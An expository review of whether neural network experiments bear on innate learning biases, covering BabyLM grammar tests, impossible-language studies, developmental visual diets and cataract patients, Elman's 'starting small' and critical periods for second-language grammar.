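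The comparison with children is loose. The rules let a model go through its text ten times, so a model with 100 million words of text can process a billion, and they do not limit computing power, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) classes only 39% of the first BabyLM collections as realistic for a child, and the model that won the 10-million-word track in 2025 used no speech addressed to children.

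BabyLM's main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the winners of the first three rounds with other models. The best scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and their combined judgments are right 96% of the time.

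The top model, GPT-BERT, trains partly by predicting missing words from the text on both sides of them, but a listener has only the words that came before. GPT-2, an older design that always predicts the next word, scored 75% after training on 100 million words.

BLiMP covers many rules that ordinary sentences show clearly. Yang and colleagues tested the rarer cases that Chomsky's argument relies on. They trained GPT-2 networks on text after removing every sentence they counted as direct evidence for the rules they tested, including the question rule. The second row below concerns words such as "herself", which in "The boy said the girl likes herself" must refer to the girl.

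| | Younger children | Older children | Network, 10 million words | Network, 50 million | Network, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an embedded clause | 38% (about 3 to 4½) | 80% (about 4½ to almost 6) | 56% | 54% | 52% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 58% (4 to 4½) | 89% (6 to 6½) | 53% | 65% | 73% |

The children did different tasks, so only the trends are comparable. The 100-million-word text also still included direct examples. The networks improved at "himself" and "herself" but not at questions. Even the 56% score is doubtful evidence of grammar, because a much simpler program that tracks sequences of up to five words scored 61% after training on the same text.

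The networks did better at rules about which parts of a sentence speakers can ask about. English speakers reject "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", for example. On these rules, the networks scored 68% with 10 million words and 82% with 100 million, while the simpler program scored 58% and 64%.

Restoring the direct examples, which Chomsky's argument treats as crucial, to the smaller collections made no consistent difference. The networks learned some rules without these examples, but did not learn the question rule even when trained on them.

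Yang and colleagues also trained a network in which the grammatical structure of each sentence guided the connections the network made between words. This improved its scores on broad grammar tests and helped with questions and with "himself" and "herself", but not with the rules about what a question can ask. A nativist could take this as partial support for innate grammar, although a separate program had worked out the structure of every training sentence, which is help a child doesn't get.

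Bazin and colleagues conclude that small language models neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor prove that Universal Grammar is necessary. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) adds that with so little data, a model's results depend mainly on its inductive bias. GPT-2's failure on questions shows that its biases are not enough, but the missing bias could be general rather than specific to language.

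### Languages no one could speak

Chomsky also claims that language models cannot explain human language because they would learn impossible languages just as easily. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim by altering the 100-million-word BabyLM text and training GPT-2 on each version. In one group of languages they shuffled the words, either at random or by a fixed rule that depended on the sentence's length. In another they reversed all or part of each sentence. In a third they moved the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural, so that it came four words after the verb.

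The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose from at each point. English, or a version very close to it, had the lowest perplexity in each group. The random shuffles were much harder to predict, but reversed sentences were only somewhat harder, and moving the verb marker made very little difference.

Kallini and colleagues tested the verb markers more closely by measuring surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability a model gives to what comes next. A marker given a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. Surprisal was lowest when the marker came straight after the verb, so the networks had learned the natural rule best, although they also learned the counting rules. The researchers then swapped parts of a network's internal activity between sentences with singular and plural subjects. This showed that the networks developed similar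 ways of tracking the subject in all three languages, but sooner with the natural rule.

Kallini and colleagues attribute the networks' preference to information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. A model that predicts one word at a time can use this without any innate grammar.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that the hardest languages were simply random or very complicated. For example, a shuffle that changes with sentence length requires the network to learn a different word order for every length. They think the languages the networks learned almost as well as English are more revealing, because a good model of a child should have trouble with them.

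Tim Hunter raised another problem in a 2025 reply that *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) cites. He objected that the experiment never compared impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. In the English-like version, the marker comes right after the verb, so that rule also depends on position. The test therefore provides little evidence about why children prefer the main-clause rule for questions.

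The result also seems to depend on English. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied the same method to other languages and found no stable boundary between possible and impossible ones. The models often learned the impossible version more easily.

Kallini and colleagues disproved the claim that language models learn every language equally well, but later work makes it unlikely that these models share human limits. Those limits are uncertain, because linguists disagree about which languages humans cannot learn, and researchers cannot test this by raising a child on reversed English.

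### A bias without written rules

If networks lack a useful bias, researchers can try to give them one. McCoy and Griffiths did this in three steps in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They first wrote a program that generates simple artificial languages from a few building blocks, such as "repeat this" or "choose one of these". In one language, each sentence might be an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B. The program was more likely to generate languages that needed fewer building blocks.

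They then drew many languages from this program and used them to adjust a network's starting weights, θ. In its simplest form, the adjustment is

θ ← θ − β∇L_test(θ − α∇L_train(θ))

The part in the last brackets is ordinary learning, in which a copy of the network takes one step to reduce its error, L_train, on some strings from a language. L_test is the copy's error on other strings from that language after this step. The original weights then take a step in the direction that would have made L_test lower. α and β set the sizes of the two steps. After training on thousands of languages, the network starts from weights that let it learn a new one quickly.

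McCoy and Griffiths tested the specially prepared network on 56 languages that were new to it. It needed only slightly more examples than a model that applied the preference for simple languages explicitly, while a standard network needed about ten times as many as that model. The prepared network could learn from 8.5 million words of parents' speech to their children, which would have taken the explicit model far too long. It handled some features of English, including nested phrases, better than a standard network.

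The experiment shows that a network can have a strong bias toward certain kinds of language without containing any written rules. Elman and colleagues would classify such a bias as an innate representation, because it lies in the weights. McCoy and Griffiths do not claim that people acquire or store their biases this way.

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that the network has only a good starting point, whereas a true prior would keep favouring simple languages throughout learning. When they trained the network for longer, it fitted its examples more closely but got worse at predicting new strings.

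They also object that the original test counted only the 25 most common strings in each language. In one language, every string is a number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 examples, none with more than 16 As, the network correctly predicted where strings with up to 38 As should end, but failed on longer ones. The network did generalise beyond its examples, but a system that had learned the rule would have no such limit.

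The criticism weakens the comparison with the explicit model more than it weakens the main point, since evolution could supply a good starting point. However, Bowers and Mitchell note that the method does not make networks much more efficient at learning real languages. A preference for simple artificial languages may be the wrong bias for English, or only part of the right one.

### An inborn pull toward speech

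The main alternative to Universal Grammar is that evolution made children pay attention to language and left a general learner to work out the rules. Byrnes suggests in *Two subsystems* that the brainstem forces attention onto speech as well as faces. He thinks curiosity alone might not be enough, because a curious learner could spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds.

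Reynolds argues in *An attentional-bias account of language emergence* (2026) that evolution selected a "binding bias", which makes infants treat speech addressed to them as especially reliable evidence. They recognise such speech by its rhythm, its melody and the speaker's eye contact. The same bias draws their own voices toward what they hear, so they need no separate system for imitation.

Reynolds compares language with echolocation. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, although humans did not evolve to do this, so a complex skill can come from general abilities. In an earlier paper, *What echolocation does and doesn’t mean for language*, he argued that natural selection for noticing the right input probably led to language in a similar way. The comparison shows that this is possible, but few people learn to echolocate, whereas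 almost every child learns a language. The attentional bias Reynolds proposes is supposed to explain the difference.

He proposes testing newborns' preferences, measuring their brain responses with near-infrared light, and simulating learners with different strengths of bias. A preference present at birth might still be learned, because a fetus can hear speech for months.

*Understanding why infant-directed speech supports learning* notes that earlier research mostly measured how much infants prefer infant-directed speech, without explaining how such speech helps them learn from moment to moment. Speech of this kind may be less important in some places. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people whose children hear very little speech addressed to them. Blind children also learn language, so eye contact cannot be essential.

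A more basic nativist objection is that an inborn pull toward voices gives a child more speech to learn from, but that speech still fits both question rules. The pull alone does not make the child choose the rule about main clauses.

Shared attention might help because it gives the child clues to what the speaker means. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) describes this as an alternative to built-in constraints on language. If a child knows that the speaker is asking whether the boy can swim, and that everyone can see him laughing, the child can use the meaning to separate the main clause from the description. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which networks learned questions better when they were given information about meaning. This is a promising answer, but the child must still connect the meaning to a general rule about word order.

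### What is left of Chomsky's claim

Nativists can still point to how little data children need. By six, children handle questions with embedded clauses well, while small networks trained on 100 million words remain near chance. Nativists can also fairly object that no community speaks reversed English, and a network that learns it almost as easily as English does not explain why.

Critics can reply that children hear voices, see what people are talking about and want to communicate, while these networks get only text. Limits on memory and the need to communicate efficiently might explain why languages resemble one another. Large models have learned the rules in Chomsky's examples, so nativists now have to argue that a general learner could not learn them from a child's experience, rather than that it could not learn them at all.

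That narrower claim is still plausible. Children seem to have some bias that small networks lack, but these experiments do not show whether it is specific to grammar. If a general network mastered embedded questions from 50 million words of speech, plus information about what the speakers were looking at and trying to do, that would be strong evidence that the bias need not be specific to grammar. Nativists could support their view by specifying Universal Grammar precisely enough to build it into a network, then showing that the network learns from ordinary speech as quickly as a child does.

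## Whether poor early vision helps later vision

A learner can acquire a useful bias without inheriting any rules if its early input is limited. Newborns see a blurred picture with low contrast and little colour, partly because the cone cells in their retinas are still immature. Turkewitz and Kenny suggested that such limits help infants to organise what they perceive. Vogelsang and colleagues have developed this idea into the "adaptive initial degradation" hypothesis, according to which the brain learns skills from poor early input and keeps them when the input improves.

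The main skill in vision is recognising things by their overall shape. A learner shown a sharp photograph of a cat might name the animal from one small patch of fur. Blur removes this detail, so the learner has to combine information from across the picture.

Researchers usually simulate poor eyesight with Gaussian blur, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours. It reduces the contrast of a repeating pattern to a fraction

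exp(−2π²σ²/d²)

of what it was, where σ is the width of the blur and d is the distance over which the pattern repeats, both in pixels. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, treat a blur of 4 pixels in an image 100 pixels wide as roughly 20/600 vision, which means seeing at 20 feet what normal eyes see at 600. A coarse pattern that repeats every 50 pixels then keeps 88% of its contrast, but a fine one that repeats every 10 pixels keeps only 4%.

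The hypothesis also requires the effects of early learning to last. This is plausible in an artificial network, which changes its connections mainly when it makes errors. If it can already recognise cats by their shape, training on sharper pictures is less likely to make it rely on fur.

### Children who skip the blurred stage

Researchers can't give healthy newborns adult eyesight to see what goes wrong, but children treated late for dense cataracts come close to this situation. They are born with the lenses of both eyes clouded, and in India many go years without treatment. Pawan Sinha, a neuroscientist at MIT, launched Project Prakash in 2005 to find and treat such children and study how they learn to see. By 2013, the project had screened over 40,000 children and operated on more than 400, according to *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"*.

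The children's eyes continue to mature behind the cataracts. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) report in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* that after surgery the children see less sharply than other people but more sharply than newborns, and that their colour sensitivity is normal within days. They therefore skip much of the period of poor vision that infants normally go through.

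Even a short period without sight can have lasting effects. Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues (2001), in *Early visual experience and face processing*, tested 14 people whose cataracts had blocked their vision for the first two to six months of life. When tested, they were 9 to 21 years old and had been able to see for at least nine years. In each trial they saw one face for a fifth of a second, then another, and judged whether the two were the same. Some pairs had different eyes and mouths, while others differed only in the spacing between features, which psychologists call configuration.

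The patients were right 80% of the time when the features differed, about the same as people of their age with normal sight. When only the spacing differed, the patients scored 62% and the people with normal sight scored 81%. Adults with normal sight did about as badly as the patients when the researchers turned these faces upside down. More practice does not seem to solve the problem. Le Grand told McMaster Daily News that even patients with 20 years of visual experience had difficulty.

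Le Grand and colleagues concluded that blurred vision in the first months prepares the brain to become expert at faces, and that later experience cannot make up for its absence. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, instead attributed the later difficulty with faces to the unusually sharp vision that followed the months of blindness. They trained a network to recognise faces from sharp images, blurred images, or one kind followed by the other. When training began with blurred images, the network's units combined information over larger areas, and it recognised faces better across a range of sharpness. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, found that early blur also helped a network learn categories of objects.

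The acuity argument fits the Project Prakash children better than it fits Le Grand and colleagues' patients. Acuity keeps improving for years after four months of age, so an infant treated by then probably missed only the blurriest part of normal development. If missing more of it does more harm, the patients who waited six months for treatment should have done worse than those who waited two. The researchers found no such relationship, though with only 14 patients they could easily have missed one. The patients also performed normally on a test of noticing where a feature lay inside a geometric pattern. A general weakness in combining information across an image might have lowered their scores on that test too, unless the patterns were simple enough to compare piece by piece.

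### Recognising things without colour

Newborns also see little colour, so the same argument predicts that they learn to recognise things by patterns of light and dark. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues*, tested ten Project Prakash children months or years after surgery. The children recognised markedly fewer objects in black-and-white pictures than in colour ones, while children of the same age with normal sight did equally well with both. The researchers suggest that the treated children came to rely too much on colour because they could see it clearly right after surgery.

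This result is now in doubt. Wallis and Martin (2025), in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, point out that some of the normally sighted children scored close to 100%, which left little room for colour to help them. They reanalysed the data using log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This scale gives more weight to gains near 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% is as large as a rise from 50% to 68%.

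Measured this way, colour helped the two groups about equally. Wallis and Martin found the data between 3 and 33 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did, depending on the assumptions they started with. Henrik Singmann, who refereed their paper, reproduced both results and argued that neither scale is clearly right. Wallis and Martin prefer theirs, but agree that the conclusion depends on which scale is used. A better experiment would use pictures hard enough that nobody scores near 100%.

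The colour study also tested neural networks, and those results do not depend on the children's scores. MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color* reports that the researchers trained one network on grey images and then colour ones, and another only on colour images. The first recognised both kinds of image well and also handled altered colours, while the second did poorly on anything except normal colour images.

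### A developmental visual diet

Lu and colleagues combined blur, contrast and colour in a single training schedule, which they call a "developmental visual diet". They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25, fitted a smooth curve to each ability, and altered the training images to match a simulated age that increased during training.

For colour, they mixed a grey copy of each image with the original, using more of the original as the simulated child grew older. For contrast, they split the image into wave-like patterns of different widths and deleted every pattern weaker than a threshold

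T = Pβ(1 − C)/max(t/λ, 1)

where P is the strength of the strongest pattern, C is contrast sensitivity as a fraction of its adult peak, and t is age in months. β sets how severe the filter is at birth, and λ affects how quickly it fades. If β is 0.0001 and C starts at zero, the filter at first deletes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power.

They then showed the networks pictures with conflicting cues, such as an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin. Shape bias is the proportion of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

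shape bias = N_shape/(N_shape + N_texture)

Adults score about 0.96, and ordinary networks usually score between 0.2 and 0.4. A standard network trained on 1.5 million photographs scored 0.34 and recognised 63.0% of ordinary test images. Lu and colleagues compared it with three versions of their diet:

- The strongest version aged by one month with each pass through the images. Its shape bias was 0.90, within the human range.
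- A balanced version aged by two months per pass and scored 0.83, but its accuracy on ordinary images was 4.3 percentage points lower than the standard network's.
- The mildest version aged by four months per pass. It scored 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the standard network, at 65.0%.

Across the settings tested, a stronger shape bias tended to come with lower accuracy, so the strongest version's advantage came with a loss of accuracy. But the mildest version more than doubled the network's shape bias without making it less accurate.

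A network can have a high shape bias without being good at recognizing whole shapes. Networks trained on photographs repainted in the style of other pictures also have a high shape bias, but they did poorly when Lu and colleagues hid shapes in scenes, such as a cat formed by the layout of a market. One of these networks identified 14% of the hidden shapes, while a standard network identified 9% and a network trained on the strongest version of the diet identified 36%. The diet therefore seems to have changed how the network combines parts of an image, although the network still missed most of the shapes.

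Networks trained on the balanced diet were also about twice as accurate as standard networks on images with severe noise, blur or simulated bad weather. They resisted adversarial attacks better too. These are small changes to an image designed to fool a network. Under one strong attack, their accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for standard networks.

Contrast, which earlier studies had mostly ignored, mattered more than blur. In this comparison, a network's shape bias was 0.73 with the contrast filter alone, 0.41 with blur alone, 0.44 with blur and colour together, and 0.85 with the full balanced diet. Lu and colleagues explain that the strong, broad patterns in an image carry most of its overall structure, whereas the weak ones mainly carry texture. Blur removes fine patterns but leaves weak, broad ones in place. They trained only one network for each combination, but the gap between 0.73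 and 0.41 is large.

This finding supports the general hypothesis but weakens the 2018 version, in which sharpness was the crucial factor. It also makes the comparison with infants less direct. Lu and colleagues based the shape of the contrast curve on measurements of people, but they chose β and λ by trying different values and seeing how the networks performed. The experiment shows that such a schedule can work, but not that an infant's contrast sensitivity is poor in the right way or by the right amount. Two other methods of simulating contrast gave similar results, so the benefit does not depend on one filter.

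### Visual pathways and blurred motion

Sinha's group at MIT has asked whether poor early vision might also help to organise the brain. Signals from the eye travel along two main pathways. Cells in the magnocellular pathway respond to large areas and rapid changes but hardly at all to colour. Most cells in the parvocellular pathway respond to fine detail and colour. Vogelsang and colleagues suggest that magnocellular cells may respond as they do because the input they first learn from is blurred and colourless.

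The researchers trained one network on blurred grey images for 100 passes, then on sharp colour images for another 100. Many of its units came to respond most strongly to broad, colourless patterns, as magnocellular cells do. A network trained only on sharp colour images developed no such group. The first network also had a stronger shape bias, which disappeared when the researchers removed less than a quarter of its units, starting with those least sensitive to colour. Removing the same number of the most colour-sensitive units had much less effect. The result held across five training runs and several versions of the network. The network with the blurred start took longer to train.

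This shows that experience could produce such a division, but not that it does so in people. Vogelsang and colleagues acknowledge that the two pathways may already differ before birth. They also mention evidence that fits their account poorly. Magnocellular cells are especially sensitive to rapid change, so if the account is right, children who skip the blurred stage should have particular trouble perceiving rapid change. But early blindness seems to harm this ability less than it harms the perception of detail.

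Newborns are also poor at seeing rapid change. In *Examining the potential functional significance of initially poor temporal acuity*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025) simulated this by blending neighbouring video frames. The networks had to recognise actions in which the order of events mattered. The table gives the networks' accuracy on clear and blended video.

| Training | Clear video | Blended video |
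|---|---|---|
| Clear throughout | 28.4% | 11.5% |
| Blended throughout | 17.4% | 25.1% |
| Blended, then clear | 26.5% | 20.6% |

The network that started with blended video kept units that responded to slow changes over many frames, even after it switched to clear video. It lost about two percentage points on clear video and gained nine on blended video. Unlike the standard network, however, it had practised on blended video, so familiarity might explain the gain. Training a network on both kinds in random order would test whether starting with blended video matters.

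### Order or variety

The same problem affects many of these experiments. A network on a developmental schedule sees more kinds of image than one trained only on sharp photographs, and variety is useful in itself. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* describes networks trained on images with different amounts of blur in no developmental order. They too relied more on shape, and their activity was more like that of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. People also see different amounts of blur throughout life because, as *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* points out, things look blurred whenever they are out of focus or at the edge of view. The first months of life might therefore contribute little to an adult's preference for shape.

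Lu and colleagues' experiments partly answer this objection. All their networks, including the standard one, saw some images that the researchers had randomly blurred or turned grey, so occasional poor images cannot explain the diet's effect. The researchers also gave some networks the same range of simulated ages in random order. Averaged over three training runs, the networks that aged normally had a consistently higher shape bias than the shuffled ones after the first 20 simulated months, so the order of the ages had an effect beyond that of their variety.

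But shuffling both removes the gradual improvement and puts sharp images near the beginning of training. If it is enough to avoid sharp images at first, a network might do just as well with a single switch from poor images to good ones, like the one the MIT networks used. Researchers also disagree about how long the poor stage should last. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) uses blurred images for only 40 of 200 passes, whereas the MIT study of visual pathways used them for half.

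The colour study is a stricter test of whether order matters, because it included a network trained on colour images first and grey ones second. MIT News reports that this network recognised black-and-white pictures less well than the network trained on grey images first, even though its more recent training on grey images should have given it an advantage. Both networks were trained on both kinds of image, so variety cannot explain the difference.

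A poor start helps most when it hides a misleading cue. In *Training with degraded data for debiased representation in neural networks*, Cheon and Paik (2025) used sets of images in which an irrelevant property usually predicted the answer. In one set, most images of a given digit were the same colour. Networks that started with grey, blurred images did much better than networks without that start when the colour no longer matched the digit. If colour had been the reliable cue and shape the misleading one, a grey start would presumably have made the networks rely on the wrong cue. The hypothesis therefore assumes that shape is usually a better guide than colour or texture in infants' surroundings.

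A more recent study suggests that a baby-like start need not reduce accuracy. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained networks without labels on videos that began grey and blurred, then continued with standard training. These networks were better at recognising objects and judging depth than networks that had only the standard training. This held for both videos from infants' head cameras and videos of single objects.

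### What else the children missed

Even if order matters in networks, it may not explain the difficulties of children who gain sight late. Those children missed the blurred stage because they were almost blind, and blindness can damage the visual system directly, as it did in Hubel and Wiesel's kittens. Vogelsang and colleagues accept that deprivation during critical periods could cause some of the children's problems, but they prefer their own explanation because it covers problems with faces, motion, incomplete shapes and black-and-white pictures. Deprivation might also cause all of these, though, if the circuits that combine information over large areas are especially vulnerable to it.

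The children may also do badly simply because they still see poorly. Le Grand and colleagues' results are evidence against this, because their patients compared features normally and those with sharper sight were no better at judging spacing. Project Prakash researchers tested this another way by having children with normal sight wear goggles that blurred their vision to about the patients' level. The children in goggles still remembered faces better than patients who had been able to see for at least three years, but the two groups did about equally well with flowers and bicycles.

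The same researchers also compared patients by how well they had seen before surgery. Those who had seen about as well as a newborn later improved at remembering both faces and objects, while those who had seen less improved only with objects, although both groups saw about equally well after surgery. The acuity argument predicts this, but the first group had also been less deprived, which could also explain the result. The evidence that the groups differed is also weak, because a statistical test of the whole pattern found no reliable effect.

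Young infants have blurred sight, and they also look at simpler scenes than older children do. *An edge-simplicity bias in the visual input to young infants* estimates that infants spend about 528 of their roughly 720 waking hours in the first three months looking at scenes with simple edges. An eight-year-old who has just had surgery walks around and looks at much more complicated scenes. According to Neuroscience News' *Visual Diet Shapes Development in Infants*, networks learned better from head-camera images in the order that infants see them than from the same kinds of image in random order. What infants look at may therefore matter as well as how clearly they see it.

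Dineen, O'Doherty and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Low Acuity in Infancy on Developing Ventral Visual Stream*, scanned the brains of 134 awake infants with normal sight, aged two or nine months, while they looked at pictures. They compared the infants' brain activity with that of neural networks trained on pictures with different amounts of blur. The networks trained on heavy blur matched the brain activity of two-month-olds better than that of older people. Blurring the pictures only when testing the networks made little difference, so the similarity probably reflects how the networks had learned. This suggests that early blur affects how the infant brain represents objects, but not that it improves later vision.

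The most direct test would be to let some children's vision sharpen gradually after surgery. The National Eye Institute, which funded the 2018 study, suggests that this might help them. If doctors randomly assigned children to temporary blurring lenses or ordinary ones, both groups would have had similar deprivation, so a lasting difference in recognising faces would have to come from how clearly they saw just after surgery. The lenses might do harm if they prolonged poor vision during a sensitive period. In older children they might do nothing, because the brain may have lost too much of its ability to change. Vogelsang, Gupta and Vogelsang (2025) give some hope that enough of this ability remains, because they found that late-sighted children could detect tiny misalignments between lines, though not as well as children with normal sight. This task requires the brain to combine signals from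 many cells.

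## Whether starting small helps learning

Some researchers think a limited start also helps people learn language. Adults remember more than toddlers and solve most problems better, but people who begin a language as adults rarely speak it as well as people who began as children. In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport considered two explanations. One was that children have constraints on learning that apply only to language and weaken with age. The other, which she called "less is more", was that children's general mental abilities grow until they interfere with learning a language.

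Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, explains how a small memory could help a child learn the parts of words. To work out that the "-s" in "dogs" means more than one, a learner has to match a piece of sound with a piece of meaning, and the number of possible matches grows quickly with the number of pieces. If a word has three parts and its meaning also has three, there are 49 ways (7 × 7) to pair one or more parts with one or more pieces of meaning. A child who catches only one part and one piece of meaning has only one pairing to consider. People's errors seem to fit this idea. Late learners often use a whole word form as a fixed unit, even where it doesn't belong, whereas young native speakers tend to leave parts out.

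### Elman's network

Elman tested a similar idea with a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word. After each word, the network copies the activity of its 70 middle units and feeds it back in with the following word, which gives it an imperfect memory of what came before. Each word had its own input unit, so the input didn't show which words were nouns or verbs.

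The network had to learn an artificial language with sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees", it had to keep track of the plural "boys" across the words "who chase dogs". When Elman trained it on the full language from the start, it failed. It sometimes matched the main verb to a distant subject but got a nearby verb wrong, as in "The boys who the girl chase see the dog". He tried other starting weights, network designs and training settings, but it still failed.

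He then trained the network in five stages, with 10,000 sentences in each. The first stage contained only simple sentences, and the share of complex ones rose by 25 percentage points at each later stage until all were complex. This time the network learned the language and could handle new sentences.

Children don't hear only simple sentences at first, so Elman also tried changing the network instead of the language. He trained it on the full mixture of sentences throughout, but erased its memory after every third or fourth word at first, then less often, and finally not at all. The first stage took 12 passes through the sentences instead of five, but the network ended up performing just as well.

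Elman argues that a network's short memory filters its input. Long sentences are mostly noise to the network, so it learns from short sentences and fragments, which are enough for it to distinguish nouns from verbs and singular from plural. When its memory improves, it can use these distinctions to learn complex sentences.

He also gave an example in which starting small is disastrous. A network has to output "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. If training doesn't include the case where both are on until late, the network typically learns to output "yes" whenever at least one is on. That rule fits all the earlier examples, and the network usually can't correct it afterwards.

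### A failed replication

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, repeated the experiment with staged sentences. Across six versions of the language, starting with easy sentences was never better, and overall it was worse. Some networks made 26 passes through sets of 10,000 sentences, three quarters of which were complex. Others made the same number of passes but spent the first 15 on easier sets. Rohde and Plaut trained 20 networks for each combination of version and order.

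Most of their languages were more like English than Elman's was. For example, any person or animal could walk, but only people could walk something else, and only a dog. Such rules let the words in an embedded clause give clues about the main subject, which makes the subject easier to remember. The more often these rules applied across clauses, the greater the advantage of starting with the full language. But the rules do not explain the disagreement with Elman, because starting small also did harm in a version without them.

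The training settings differed too. Elman's starting weights were all within 0.001 of zero, while Rohde and Plaut's ranged from −1 to 1. His learning rate was 25 times theirs, and he measured errors differently. When Rohde and Plaut used settings like his, starting with the full language still gave a lower error than starting small (0.088 against 0.107). Both errors were far above the 0.0042 that networks reached with Rohde and Plaut's own settings.

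This suggests that Elman's settings made the language hard to learn in any order. The tiny starting weights may be partly responsible, because an error signal almost disappears as it passes back through them. However, Rohde and Plaut could not reproduce the benefit Elman found, so it is still unclear why starting with easy sentences let his network succeed.

Rohde and Plaut did find that starting small helped when every sentence was complex and the embedded clauses contained no information about the main ones. In that case, starting with simpler sentences reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.064. Natural sentences are rarely like this. Rohde and Plaut argue that recurrent networks learn links between nearby words first in any case, and then learn links between words farther apart. Withholding complex sentences at first may only cause the network to learn patterns that it later has to unlearn.

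Rohde and Plaut did not properly test Elman's other method, the growing memory. They mention preliminary results that showed no benefit, but give no details. They thought the method unlikely to help, partly because they understood Elman to have found it less effective than staged sentences, but his 1993 paper reports that the two methods worked equally well.

In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) also questioned a famous reason for thinking that children need special help with language. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that a learner who hears only correct sentences cannot reliably identify most of the interesting kinds of language. If the learner's grammar allows too much, no correct sentence will ever contradict it. But Gold's proof lets the sentences be chosen in almost any way. In real speech, some constructions are predictably more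 common than others, so a learner that keeps predicting the next word can notice when a form it expects never appears.

### Curricula and memory in modern language models

Researchers have since tried both of Elman's methods on modern language models. The BabyLM challenge is a good test of curricula because its small training sets leave plenty of room for improvement. In the first round, 13 teams (42%) used some kind of curriculum, making it the most popular approach. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that most of these attempts did not consistently improve results, although one curriculum model did well. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that curricula were again the most popular approach in the second round.

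These results are evidence against curricula in general, but they don't rule out every kind. Each team had to decide which text was easy, and text that is easy for a child may not be the most useful starting point for a network.

Limiting memory looks more promising. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that transformers learned language better when their memory faded, as human memory does. In the same year, Masato Mita, Ryo Yoshida and Yohei Oseki followed Elman more closely by giving language models a working memory that grows during training. They argue that this growth shapes the critical period for language.

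Transformers may benefit from memory limits more than Elman's kind of network does. A standard transformer has direct access to every earlier word in its input, while a simple recurrent network already loses information about earlier words. A fading memory gives the transformer a bias toward nearby words, which are often the most informative. This bias could help even if the memory never improved, so results support Elman's idea only if models whose memory grows during training learn better than models whose memory stays short.

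### When people stop learning grammar easily

If "less is more" is right, the ability to learn grammar should decline as memory grows during childhood. This is hard to measure because adults learn faster than children in the first few months, and children's advantage appears only after years. Most studies have therefore compared the age at which people started a language with how well they eventually spoke it.

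Such comparisons can be misleading. Suppose that the ability to learn grammar collapses at 15 and that mastering a language takes ten years. Someone who starts at six has only nine years before the collapse. People who started after the age of five would speak less well as adults, even though their ability to learn did not change at five.

Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, separated ability from final skill by testing 669,498 people of many ages and backgrounds. They attracted so many with an online grammar quiz that guessed each person's native language and dialect of English. They then modelled a person's knowledge of grammar at age t as

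g(t) = 1 − exp(−∫ E r(s) ds)

where the integral runs from the age at which the person first met English to age t. E allows for how much English the person hears, and r(s) is the ability to learn at age s. Knowledge rises quickly at first and then levels off as it approaches 1. The researchers assumed that r stays constant until some age and then falls, and let the data determine when and how steeply.

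In the best-fitting model, the ability to learn grammar began to fall at 17.4 years. This model accounted for 89% of the variation in average scores, compared with 66% for a model in which the ability never changed. Because grammar takes so long to master, people had to start learning by about age 10 to 12 to reach the level of a native speaker. Native speakers continued to improve slightly until about 30.

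Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, added more people from the same quiz and used a more flexible curve, since the original model tended to produce sharp drops. Their estimates of the age at which the period closes were all close to 18, with margins of error of about a year.

Van der Slik and colleagues (2022), in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, think the single cut-off comes from combining different kinds of learner. They analysed the original data separately for each group. A model without a sudden break fitted better for people who spoke only English, for bilinguals and for those who had moved to an English-speaking country early. A model with a break fitted better only for people who had learned English abroad or moved later. That break came at about 19, and they attribute it to schooling.

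This is a serious objection, because a biological cut-off should appear in every group. Chen and Hartshorne's flexible curve does not fully answer it, since they too estimated one curve for everybody. But native speakers are hard to judge, because most score near the top of the quiz well before 17, so a later change would be hard to see.

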